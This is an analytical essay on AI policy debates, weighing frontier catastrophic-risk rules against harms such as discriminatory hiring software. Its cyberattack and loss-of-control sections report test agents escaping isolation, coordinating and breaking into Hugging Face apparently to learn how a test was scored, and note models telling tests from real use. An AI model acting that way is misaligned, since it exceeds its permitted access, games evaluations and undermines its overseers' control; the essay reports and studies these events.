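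The best argument for the category is administrative. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making the frontier the "primary focus of short-term AI policy", partly because so few firms build such systems that a state can supervise them without hiring many new officials. Employers who use automated hiring tools are far more numerous, so critics have reason to worry that a government with limited staff may regulate the dozen companies it can easily find and leave the employers for later.

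### Discrimination in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union offers the clearest case of a social harm being dropped from a list of risks. Its AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models that significantly affects the European market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's preamble also mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The European Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice spelling out what developers must do, with advice from about a thousand participants.

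The experts' first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. In March 2025, the third draft moved discrimination to a list of further risks that companies would only have to consider. The final code, in July 2025, lists four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

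Maldonado writes that the code "narrows systemic risk" to these four, which is slightly too strong. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and an appendix lists fundamental rights among the areas to examine. But while every signatory must assess the four specified risks, it assesses discrimination only if it decides that its own model poses a systemic risk of that kind. This open-ended duty to search is unlikely to produce much, since Stelling and colleagues found that most companies make almost no commitment to look for unidentified risks.

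The drafters had a legal reason for the change. A systemic risk must be *specific* to the most advanced abilities, and a small ranking program can discriminate as easily as a large language model. Campaigners suspected pressure from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, and the German group LobbyControl reported that model developers had privileged access to the drafters through dedicated workshops. But the companies did not get everything they might have wanted. Harmful manipulation stayed on the list, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list a few months earlier.

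The four specified risks are nearly the same as the four examples that Anderljung and colleagues gave two years earlier, with manipulation in place of disinformation. The match is good evidence that one research community's view of which risks matter entered European law largely unchanged, though it does not prove that the code's drafters copied the paper, because safety researchers had discussed these dangers before 2023. That view then returned to the companies, since the same four risks make up the list in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

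### Catastrophe in the state laws

American states have gone further than the EU in writing catastrophe into law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

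| Law | Models covered | Developers with the strictest duties | Harm in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue of at least $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Mass casualties or billion-dollar damage |
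| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Mass casualties or billion-dollar damage |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Any size | Four specified risks, and others the developer identifies |

California's SB 53 excludes biased hiring more firmly than OpenAI's own criteria do. Under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, a critic can at least argue that the total economic loss is large enough to qualify. The only financial losses SB 53 counts are property losses, so lost wages probably would not qualify. The loss must also come from a single incident in which the model did one of three things listed in the law. An employer could therefore use a frontier model to illegally reject a million applicants without meeting the definition.

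New York's RAISE Act originally used different language. The version legislators passed in 2025 defined "critical harm" as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also set a compute-cost floor of $100 million and covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. According to Maldonado, amendments in March 2026 replaced the act's model definitions with California's. Illinois and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives use matching definitions. Lawmakers who copy the definition avoid giving companies contradictory rules, but they also skip the question of whether it covers the right harms.

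Maldonado defends the result. She writes that these laws are "not specifically designed to protect privacy or civil rights" and that discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data belong in a separate layer of law that regulates how people use a system. On this view, the category "frontier" would lose its purpose if legislators put every harm into it. Her defense is reassuring only if that separate layer exists and works.

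### The laws on automated decisions

The other layer does exist in the three American states that she names. Since January 2026, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act have barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating in recruitment, promotion or dismissal, and have required them to tell workers when they use it for such decisions. California's civil-rights regulators wrote rules, in force since October 2025, that apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring tools. From January 2027, rules from the state's privacy agency are due to give people notice of significant automated decisions and, in some cases, a way to opt out.

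None of these rules has a compute threshold, so the hypothetical vendor's customers would have to follow them. Illinois and California, which also have frontier laws, both passed or applied rules on discrimination. There is no sign that legislators thought they had to choose between the two subjects.

Colorado's example is less encouraging. Its 2024 act, the first broad American law on automated decisions, would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new statute, which covers automated decision-making technology and begins in January 2027, drops the general duty of care and relies mostly on notices, explanations and human review.

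The pressure on Colorado had little to do with fears of catastrophic AI. Technology companies and investors had complained about costs, and Governor Jared Polis had signed the original law with reservations. In December 2025 Trump singled out Colorado's law in an executive order against state AI laws, claiming that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to produce false results.

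In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, Williams and Winters (2025) offer another explanation of why such laws struggle. They work for two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America. They blame the word "AI", which covers résumé scanners, chatbots and route planners alike. This lets an opponent present a bill about hiring software as a vote on technological progress, and legislators back away for fear of obstructing advances such as a cure for cancer. Williams and Winters recommend that each law name a particular technology and a particular harm, for example by requiring tests for accuracy and bias before anyone sells an automated decision system. By that standard "frontier AI" is an unusually good term because it tells lawmakers fairly precisely which companies a bill covers, whereas the present-day harms that concern the critics have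 no comparably handy name.

### Newsom's veto

A year before he signed SB 53, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill on the same subject, for reasons that resemble the critics'. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made them liable if they failed. Its final version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and substantially fine-tuned versions of those models. In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

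If concern about catastrophic risk dominated lawmaking in California, this bill should have become law. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, so it is also hard to see frontier laws simply as rules that large companies wanted. But their opposition is a reason to read the governor's message cautiously, because a governor who wants to spare a major local industry may find it convenient to say that a bill regulates the wrong thing.

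Newsom then signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models and ignores the setting in which people use them. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in requiring less. It relies on published frameworks and incident reports and omits the earlier bill's liability for catastrophic harm. Two weeks after signing it, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have required employers to notify workers about automated decisions and limited how much employers could rely on them. This time he objected that the notification requirements were unfocused and would burden companies that used harmless tools, and he pointed to the privacy agency's new rules.

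Newsom did not cite SB 53 as a reason for rejecting SB 7. A critic could still read the two decisions as a trade in which he regulated frontier AI and spared employers, but they are more consistent with a general preference for light rules on risks ranging from pandemics to unfair dismissals.

### Why Europe postponed its rules on hiring software

The EU provides the strongest evidence that rules on present-day harms lose out. Its AI Act treats software for recruitment, credit scoring and welfare decisions as high-risk, whatever the size of the company that makes it. Providers will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. It delayed the duties by sixteen months, to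 2 December 2027, and gave high-risk AI in products such as machinery until August 2028.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Developers have had duties under them since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties with fines. So if an employer in Europe uses a frontier model to screen applicants, the Commission can now fine the model's developer for neglecting the risk of a cyberattack, but the rules on the hiring system itself will not apply for more than a year.

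Applicants have some protection in the meantime. European data-protection law restricts decisions made entirely by machine, and employment discrimination is illegal with or without AI. The first parts of the AI Act to apply also addressed current practices. Since February 2025, six months before the duties on general-purpose models began, the Act has banned social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet and, with exceptions, emotion recognition at work. The amending law that postponed the high-risk duties also added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. That ban applies from 2 December 2026, eleven months after the Grok scandal, and has no threshold for computing power or the number of victims.

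The public arguments for the delay do not suggest that the catastrophic framing caused it, since supporters of the delay did not argue that hiring software mattered less than loss of control. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused at first. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and author of an influential report on European competitiveness, called for a pause on the high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed one in November. Its main justification was that the technical standards companies would need to comply were not ready.

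That justification was true, and it helps to explain why the two sets of rules diverged. The code of practice was finished in July 2025, so developers of general-purpose models knew what the Commission expected. The committees writing the standards for high-risk systems had missed their deadline. Their job was harder because their requirements had to suit a bank, a hospital and a recruitment agency, while the code had to suit only a few developers.

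Lobbying clearly affected the politics. Marsh reported that technology companies had spent €113 million lobbying the EU in a single year, compared with the roughly €2 million that a leading fund for European civil society spent on AI advocacy. The high-risk rules also affected many more industries. Delaying them helps every bank, insurer and manufacturer that uses a high-risk system, while delaying the rules for general-purpose models would have helped only a few companies, most of them American. The money and the unfinished standards are enough to explain the outcome, whether or not fears of extinction played a part.

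The framing might still have contributed indirectly. The Commission organised the drafting of the code itself, and quickly, but left the high-risk standards to industry-heavy standards bodies. If officials had treated hiring software as equally urgent, they might have pushed those bodies harder or written interim rules. But the Commission had chosen to rely on standards bodies when it proposed the Act in April 2021, more than two years before the Bletchley summit on frontier AI. To show that the framing mattered, a critic would need evidence that officials moved staff or political effort from the high-risk standards to the code, and the public explanations for the delay contain no such evidence.

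## Whether the risks in the frameworks are speculative

Lawmakers in the EU and California passed laws covering much the same dangers that companies had already put in their frameworks. If those dangers are real and close, even someone who also wants strict rules on hiring software could defend that choice. The AI ethics critics who make the priority claim say the dangers are mostly conjecture and that harms people can already document should come first.

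### The case for putting documented harm first

In DAIR's 2023 *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". They called the risks in the pause letter hypothetical and blamed "a dangerous ideology called longtermism" for the attention these received. Part of the argument is that a government with limited time should start with harms anyone can check, such as whether a face-analysis program fails on darker-skinned women.

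The rest of the critique is about responsibility. People who talk about machines with minds of their own leave out the employer who buys hiring software and acts on its scores. The writer Richard Seymour, quoted in The Nation, calls such talk "tech fetishism" and says that "the purposes embodied in any technology, are human purposes".

AlgorithmWatch adds an argument about companies' self-interest. Loi and colleagues write that "longtermist ethics conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models". If AI stays controllable, the company keeps its profits, and if it does not, nobody will be left to care about profits. Compensating rejected applicants would cost money now. Loi and colleagues also object to the assumption that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, because officials who accept it ask how to align the machine with human values and stop asking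 whether anyone should build it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Margaret Mitchell, make a related argument that the emphasis on artificial general intelligence makes it harder for the research field to give good reasons for its goals.

Loi and colleagues' deepest objection is moral. They argue that a policy of preventing extinction first is not neutral, even though almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. The ranking depends on adding up benefits and losses across people, so it excludes from the start the view that benefits elsewhere cannot outweigh a violation of basic rights.

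The argument from self-interest works better against forecasts of superintelligence than against the frameworks. A model that helps criminals break into banks threatens its developer's business today, and guarding against it is expensive. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's new monitoring raises its computing overhead during development by 20%. A profitable warning can also be true, as when a vaccine manufacturer warns about measles. A company's interest is a reason to give its testimony less weight and to look for evidence from people who don't share that interest.

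The critics don't really hold that speculative risks must always wait, either. Much of "Stochastic Parrots", which appeared in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT, warned about what would happen if companies kept building larger models.

### The argument about ideological roots

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a 2024 paper, attacking the movement behind these forecasts. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance humans with technology, extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of mind, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here refers to a community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning.

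According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres's paper traces the values behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among people building such systems, who use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They also argue, according to the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that engineers cannot properly test an undefined system for safety as they can one built for a specific application.

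An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered correlation and regression, and economists now use regression to measure racial pay gaps. Likewise, whether a model can break into a company's network does not depend on what its makers believe about space settlement.

Where a claim comes from matters more when it rests on the judgment of the people making it. Estimates of extinction risk rest on such judgment, and members of a community that recruits people who find these estimates plausible will agree with one another more than independent observers would. Origins also matter for questions of value. Technical work can't settle who counts as the "humanity" that AI should benefit, and a movement with a poor record on whose lives matter deserves suspicion when it offers an answer.

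In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that the label lumps together people who disagree about almost everything. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths. They share some premises, as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in voting, but many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also argues that the real dispute is factual, because whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within 30 years.

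Brennan is right that hardly anyone devotes a career to AI risk because of a one-in-a-billion chance. But Brennan goes too far in saying that philosophy plays almost no part in the dispute, since the two sides also disagree about whom to protect first.

The frameworks partly meet Gebru and Torres's demand on testing. A threshold for help with biological weapons describes a particular ability, which is easier to test for than "general intelligence". Their objection is stronger against thresholds for loss of control, because developers are still unsure what to measure.

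### Why safety researchers want to act early

Industry leaders and researchers stated the opposite priority in May 2023, when they signed a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, along with more than 350 others (Goudarzi, 2023). They gave no argument, but the usual one is that the possible loss is enormous and irreversible, and that protection takes time to build.

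The argument from scale doesn't need the trillions of future people that AlgorithmWatch objects to. Suppose that the chance of AI killing everyone alive is 0.1%. The expected number of deaths among people living today is:

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8 million

At one chance in ten million, the same calculation gives 800. Researchers' estimates span that whole range and beyond, and there is no accepted method for choosing among them. Leaving future generations out therefore removes one of AlgorithmWatch's objections, but the result still depends on a guess about the probability.

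Irreversibility is a stronger reason to prepare because it doesn't require an exact probability. Waiting for proof does far more damage when the harm is an epidemic than when a court can still compensate the victims. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench useless rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed. They say the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest, which is partly why they concentrate on emerging risks. The critics conclude from the same lack of understanding that governments should spend their effort elsewhere.

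The philosopher Seth Lazar takes a middle position in "Anticipatory AI Ethics", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He accepts several of the critics' points. He finds much of the theory of existential risk deterministic, since some of its supporters think they need to know nothing about the world a superintelligence would arrive in. He also lists failed predictions, including that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions by itself and that recommendation algorithms would inevitably trap people in filter bubbles.

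Even so, he thinks that ethicists have to look ahead when technology is changing quickly, a discovery can reach the public soon afterwards, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and somebody can still influence which one occurs. His main example comes from the critics' own field. He argues that discriminatory algorithms have so far done less damage than a reader of the research might have feared, because researchers exposed the bias early, proposed remedies and campaigned against the worst systems.

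A critic could dispute the example by pointing to the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Nobody can measure how much worse things would have been without the early research. But if Lazar is even partly right, that research helped reduce discrimination, as safety researchers hope their work will reduce the risk from biological weapons.

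To keep such work from becoming fantasy, Lazar limits it to a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI and institutions. Within it, he would take a plausible extension of an existing system, place it in society as it is, and ask which of its features make particular harms more likely, without trying to predict how things will turn out. For example, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision, will probably concentrate power further if they arrive in an economy dominated by a few platforms.

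A capability threshold is conditional in the same way. However, Lazar's method also requires a realistic account of the society that receives the technology, and most frameworks contain little on that. He also criticises ethicists who study only the worst outcomes, because they offer no guidance for the more likely worlds in which AI changes society drastically and everyone survives. His defence of looking ahead would apply to mass surveillance and job losses as much as to epidemics.

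Lazar thinks people can reasonably disagree about whether highly transformative AI lies within the horizon. He thinks it does, provided that such systems resemble today's and arrive in a world still much like ours.

### Cyberattacks and the Hugging Face break-in

Cyberattacks are the least speculative of the risks in the frameworks. Even before 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-linked groups were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

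In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible, or move to contain them, until 20 July.

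Other developers had similar incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April. eWeek reported that Meta had also revealed a case.

These events are strong evidence of AI's hacking ability but weaker evidence about damage, because they happened in tests meant to elicit that ability and no published account suggests losses anywhere near OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Even so, a critic who called AI-driven hacking hypothetical in 2023 could not accurately call it that now.

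Critics read the same events differently. An article in The Contrarian calls superintelligence an "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for an arrangement that lets people pass on blame until nobody has it. It argues that OpenAI presented the agents as a mysterious creature it had discovered, when it should have told the public "look at this weapon we made and the crime we did with it". The article also points to lax security and questions METR's independence because a senior person there expects a technological singularity, a runaway advance in machine intelligence, within about a decade.

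The article is persuasive about responsibility. OpenAI chose to run the tests, and Anthropic itself described its tests as misconfigured, so these were management failures, much like Uber's failure to supervise its safety drivers. The doubt about METR matters less because Hugging Face, which had no reason to make OpenAI's technology look impressive, had disclosed the attack before METR wrote anything.

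But blaming the company does not make the danger less real. OpenAI can only have been reckless if the agents were capable of harm, and the article grants that the attack was "a strong demonstration of a dangerous technology". The episode casts more doubt on the frameworks as a safeguard, because the break-in happened during internal testing and OpenAI's thresholds required little before release unless a model reached the Critical level.

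### Biology and the novice trial

There is much less evidence on biological weapons, and no publicly known attack has depended on AI. Bengio and colleagues describe how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That precaution is reasonable for pathogens, but it shows little about how dangerous the models were.

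The best test so far is a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they assigned 153 people with little experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models while attempting practical tasks that resemble parts of the work of producing a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance.

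This is good evidence for the critics. The models of the time scored very well on written biology questions, so the result fits Bender's doubts about test scores. The frameworks' case for a biological threshold relies on the assumption that a knowledgeable model will make an unskilled person dangerous, and here the models mostly did not.

The result is less reassuring than it seems, because the percentages correspond to only four people out of 77 with AI and five out of 76 without it. With so few successes, a trial of this size would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI had roughly tripled the completion rate. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with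 a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

The trial also tested beginners using models that are now more than a year old, so it cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist or a state programme. No comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models seems to have appeared. The claim that AI greatly helps novices was probably speculative in mid-2025, and nobody outside the companies seems to have good evidence about it now. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about longtermism.

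### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. From evidence up to December 2025, they concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities this would require. The Hugging Face attack does not meet the definition, because OpenAI stopped the agents after identifying them.

The incident is still relevant. METR concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had warned of this general kind of failure ten years earlier, in 2016, when it described systems that find unintended ways to obtain a high score. OpenAI also took a week to recognise the agents as its own, which weakens the assumption that a developer would notice quickly.

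Extinction would require much more. A system would have to keep operating despite its developer's determined efforts to stop it, acquire resources, and overcome everyone else who tried to stop it. The 2026 incidents are relevant to the first step. For the later steps, researchers rely on models, controlled experiments and theory. Tests may not settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so a reassuring result could be misleading.

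A rule that only documented harm counts would always exclude extinction, however likely it was, because nobody would be left to document it. That is a good reason to reject the rule. It is also a reason to press safety researchers for predictions that could be proved wrong before any catastrophe, like the one about scores.

### The alarm after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned and left the field after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build a superintelligence that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts.

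Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the exchange the next day. Hubinger also rated the risk from current models as low, which much of the coverage left out. The Czech report *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (Computertrends, 2026) noted that his figure was a personal estimate and that many researchers put the risk far lower or at zero.

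Many critics saw the old pattern again. An essay in Prospect pointed out that the claims were not new, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014. It also complained that journalists rarely asked where the estimates came from. Bender lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with insiders believed and critics ignored or labelled sceptics. Jack Stilgoe warned that governments will lose sight of who holds power now if they build regulation around "a future fantasy". The Contrarian suggested that a slowdown might help some companies make more money before going public. From the opposite political side, David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors.

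Coxon anticipated the charge that his warning was marketing. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported. His conduct supports him, since he gave up his job and, according to NDTV, left before his equity had vested. He also asked for measures that would be costly to his former employers, including agreements between rival companies to slow down and a temporary ban on certain advances. Companies may still benefit from sincere warnings, but the theory that the whole alarm was marketing doesn't explain his resignation well.

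Bender's point about expertise is harder to answer. People who train models know a great deal about what those models can do but have no special knowledge of how governments, armies or courts would respond to a dangerous one. An estimate of extinction risk depends on both. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior people in the field tend to be more worried. This could be because experience teaches them something, or because people who take the danger seriously are more likely to join a company like Anthropic and stay there.

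Some critics conceded more than they had in 2023. The Nation argued that the real threat was AI obeying its human masters, but it also called AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons, said the researchers' fears could not be wholly dismissed, and wanted AI companies nationalised. The Contrarian was glad that more lawmakers were talking seriously about regulation. This leaves open whether the alarm also drew lawmakers' attention away from other harms.

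Hubinger considers present models unlikely to destroy humanity, so he and Stilgoe may disagree less about current technology than the headlines suggested. They disagree about what companies will be able to build within a few years, and about whether rules for it can wait until somebody has built it. Coxon says that neither of his former employers is acting responsibly, and he doesn't trust competing companies to slow down on their own.

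## Whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces attention to present-day harms

The complaint that headlines about extinction draw attention away from the people AI already harms dates from the start of the chatbot boom, and the alarm of September 2026 revived it. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply. The complaint is a claim about cause and effect, so it could be wrong even if superintelligence never arrives. It may also be true of some groups and false of others, because voters, newspapers, donors and researchers divide their attention differently.

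### The argument in premises

Critics have argued mostly in interviews and opinion pieces that talk of existential risk distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) draws on these sources to reconstruct the argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI. The second is that talk with these effects distracts from addressing present harms. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute one of them.

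Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

| Alleged effect | Has it happened? | Did the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown, since money could go to both problems |
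| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly: they are prominent, but so are academics and campaigners | Unlikely; they already had power and resources | It could, but companies resist regulation anyway |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Little evidence | Unlikely | Somewhat, if they also played down current harms |
| Politicians aim bills at future AI | Evidence points the other way | Evidence points the other way | In principle |

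They also doubt the second premise, because attention is not always zero-sum and worry about one danger of a technology can spread to others. They concede some conflict between the two concerns. A person worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice and abuse from the training data, while a person worried about extinction may think this achieves nothing. Overall, they find the claims about distraction "largely unsupported".

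One of the paper's seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and so has a stake in the paper's conclusion. The others are academics, and anyone can check the reasoning, so a bigger problem is that the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. The paper's example of a politician resisting the catastrophic framing is Newsom's veto of SB 1047, but he signed SB 53 a year later. Its example of a company worried about present harms is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took an image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. A company's response to public embarrassment is weak evidence of how it usually divides its budget.

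They are more convincing when they say that a company takes a risk if it tries to avoid regulation by scaring people about its own product. Companies that warned of catastrophe did get laws about it. But those laws mostly require developers to publish frameworks, which the largest developers were already doing, so the added burden was small.

The reconstruction also includes more claims than critics need to make. Its second premise combines all four effects, but a critic could drop three and keep the fourth. The list of effects omits research, although Roytburg and Miller focus their version of the argument on talent and funding. Swoboda and colleagues have shown that several popular versions lack evidence, but a version about grants and careers remains unresolved.

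### What headlines do to public opinion

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on ordinary people. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

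Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June, so participants had taken the headlines in. If the distraction argument applied to them, the headlines should also have lowered their ratings of *immediate* risks. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group.

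| Rating of immediate risks | First measurement | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, but only the February one is statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjust for the number of hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42 is the only result that fits the distraction argument. It narrowly misses significance after the same adjustment, and it did not recur in June. The June result deserves more weight because that experiment was larger and its participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. But it was not an exact replication, because half of the May sample was British and none of the June sample was.

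In June, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of present problems.

The word "automatically" matters because the experiments did not make participants choose between risks. Participants rated each risk on its own scale, so they could be very worried about all of them. A minister with one slot in the legislative timetable, or a grant officer with a fixed budget, has to leave something out. Participants also read only a few headlines once, whereas regular newspaper readers have seen such stories for years. The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people indifferent to bias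 and job losses, but they do not show how institutions behave.

When the study appeared, one of the critics, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for disputing inflated claims about AI, wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the fear had not come true for individuals' opinions or for the coalitions that lobby governments. In his view, safety and ethics groups had benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

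The public may pay too little attention to extinction risk for it to displace attention to present-day harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

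Trippenbach and colleagues, campaigners who take extinction seriously, recommend talking about everyday harms because this would build demand for AI rules in general. Their advice gives people worried about catastrophe a reason to draw attention to present-day harms, which is the opposite of displacement. Critics may still object if the suffering of a laid-off worker is used only to interest voters in something else. The data end in 2025, a year before Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, so the public may be paying more attention to extinction now.

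### News coverage and funding

Existential risk makes up a small part of the news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news reports from six regions by the kinds of risk they covered, and a report could count under more than one. In North America, 50.9% of the coverage dealt with societal risks, 32.9% with legal and rights-related risks, and 6.7% with existential risks. The existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%.

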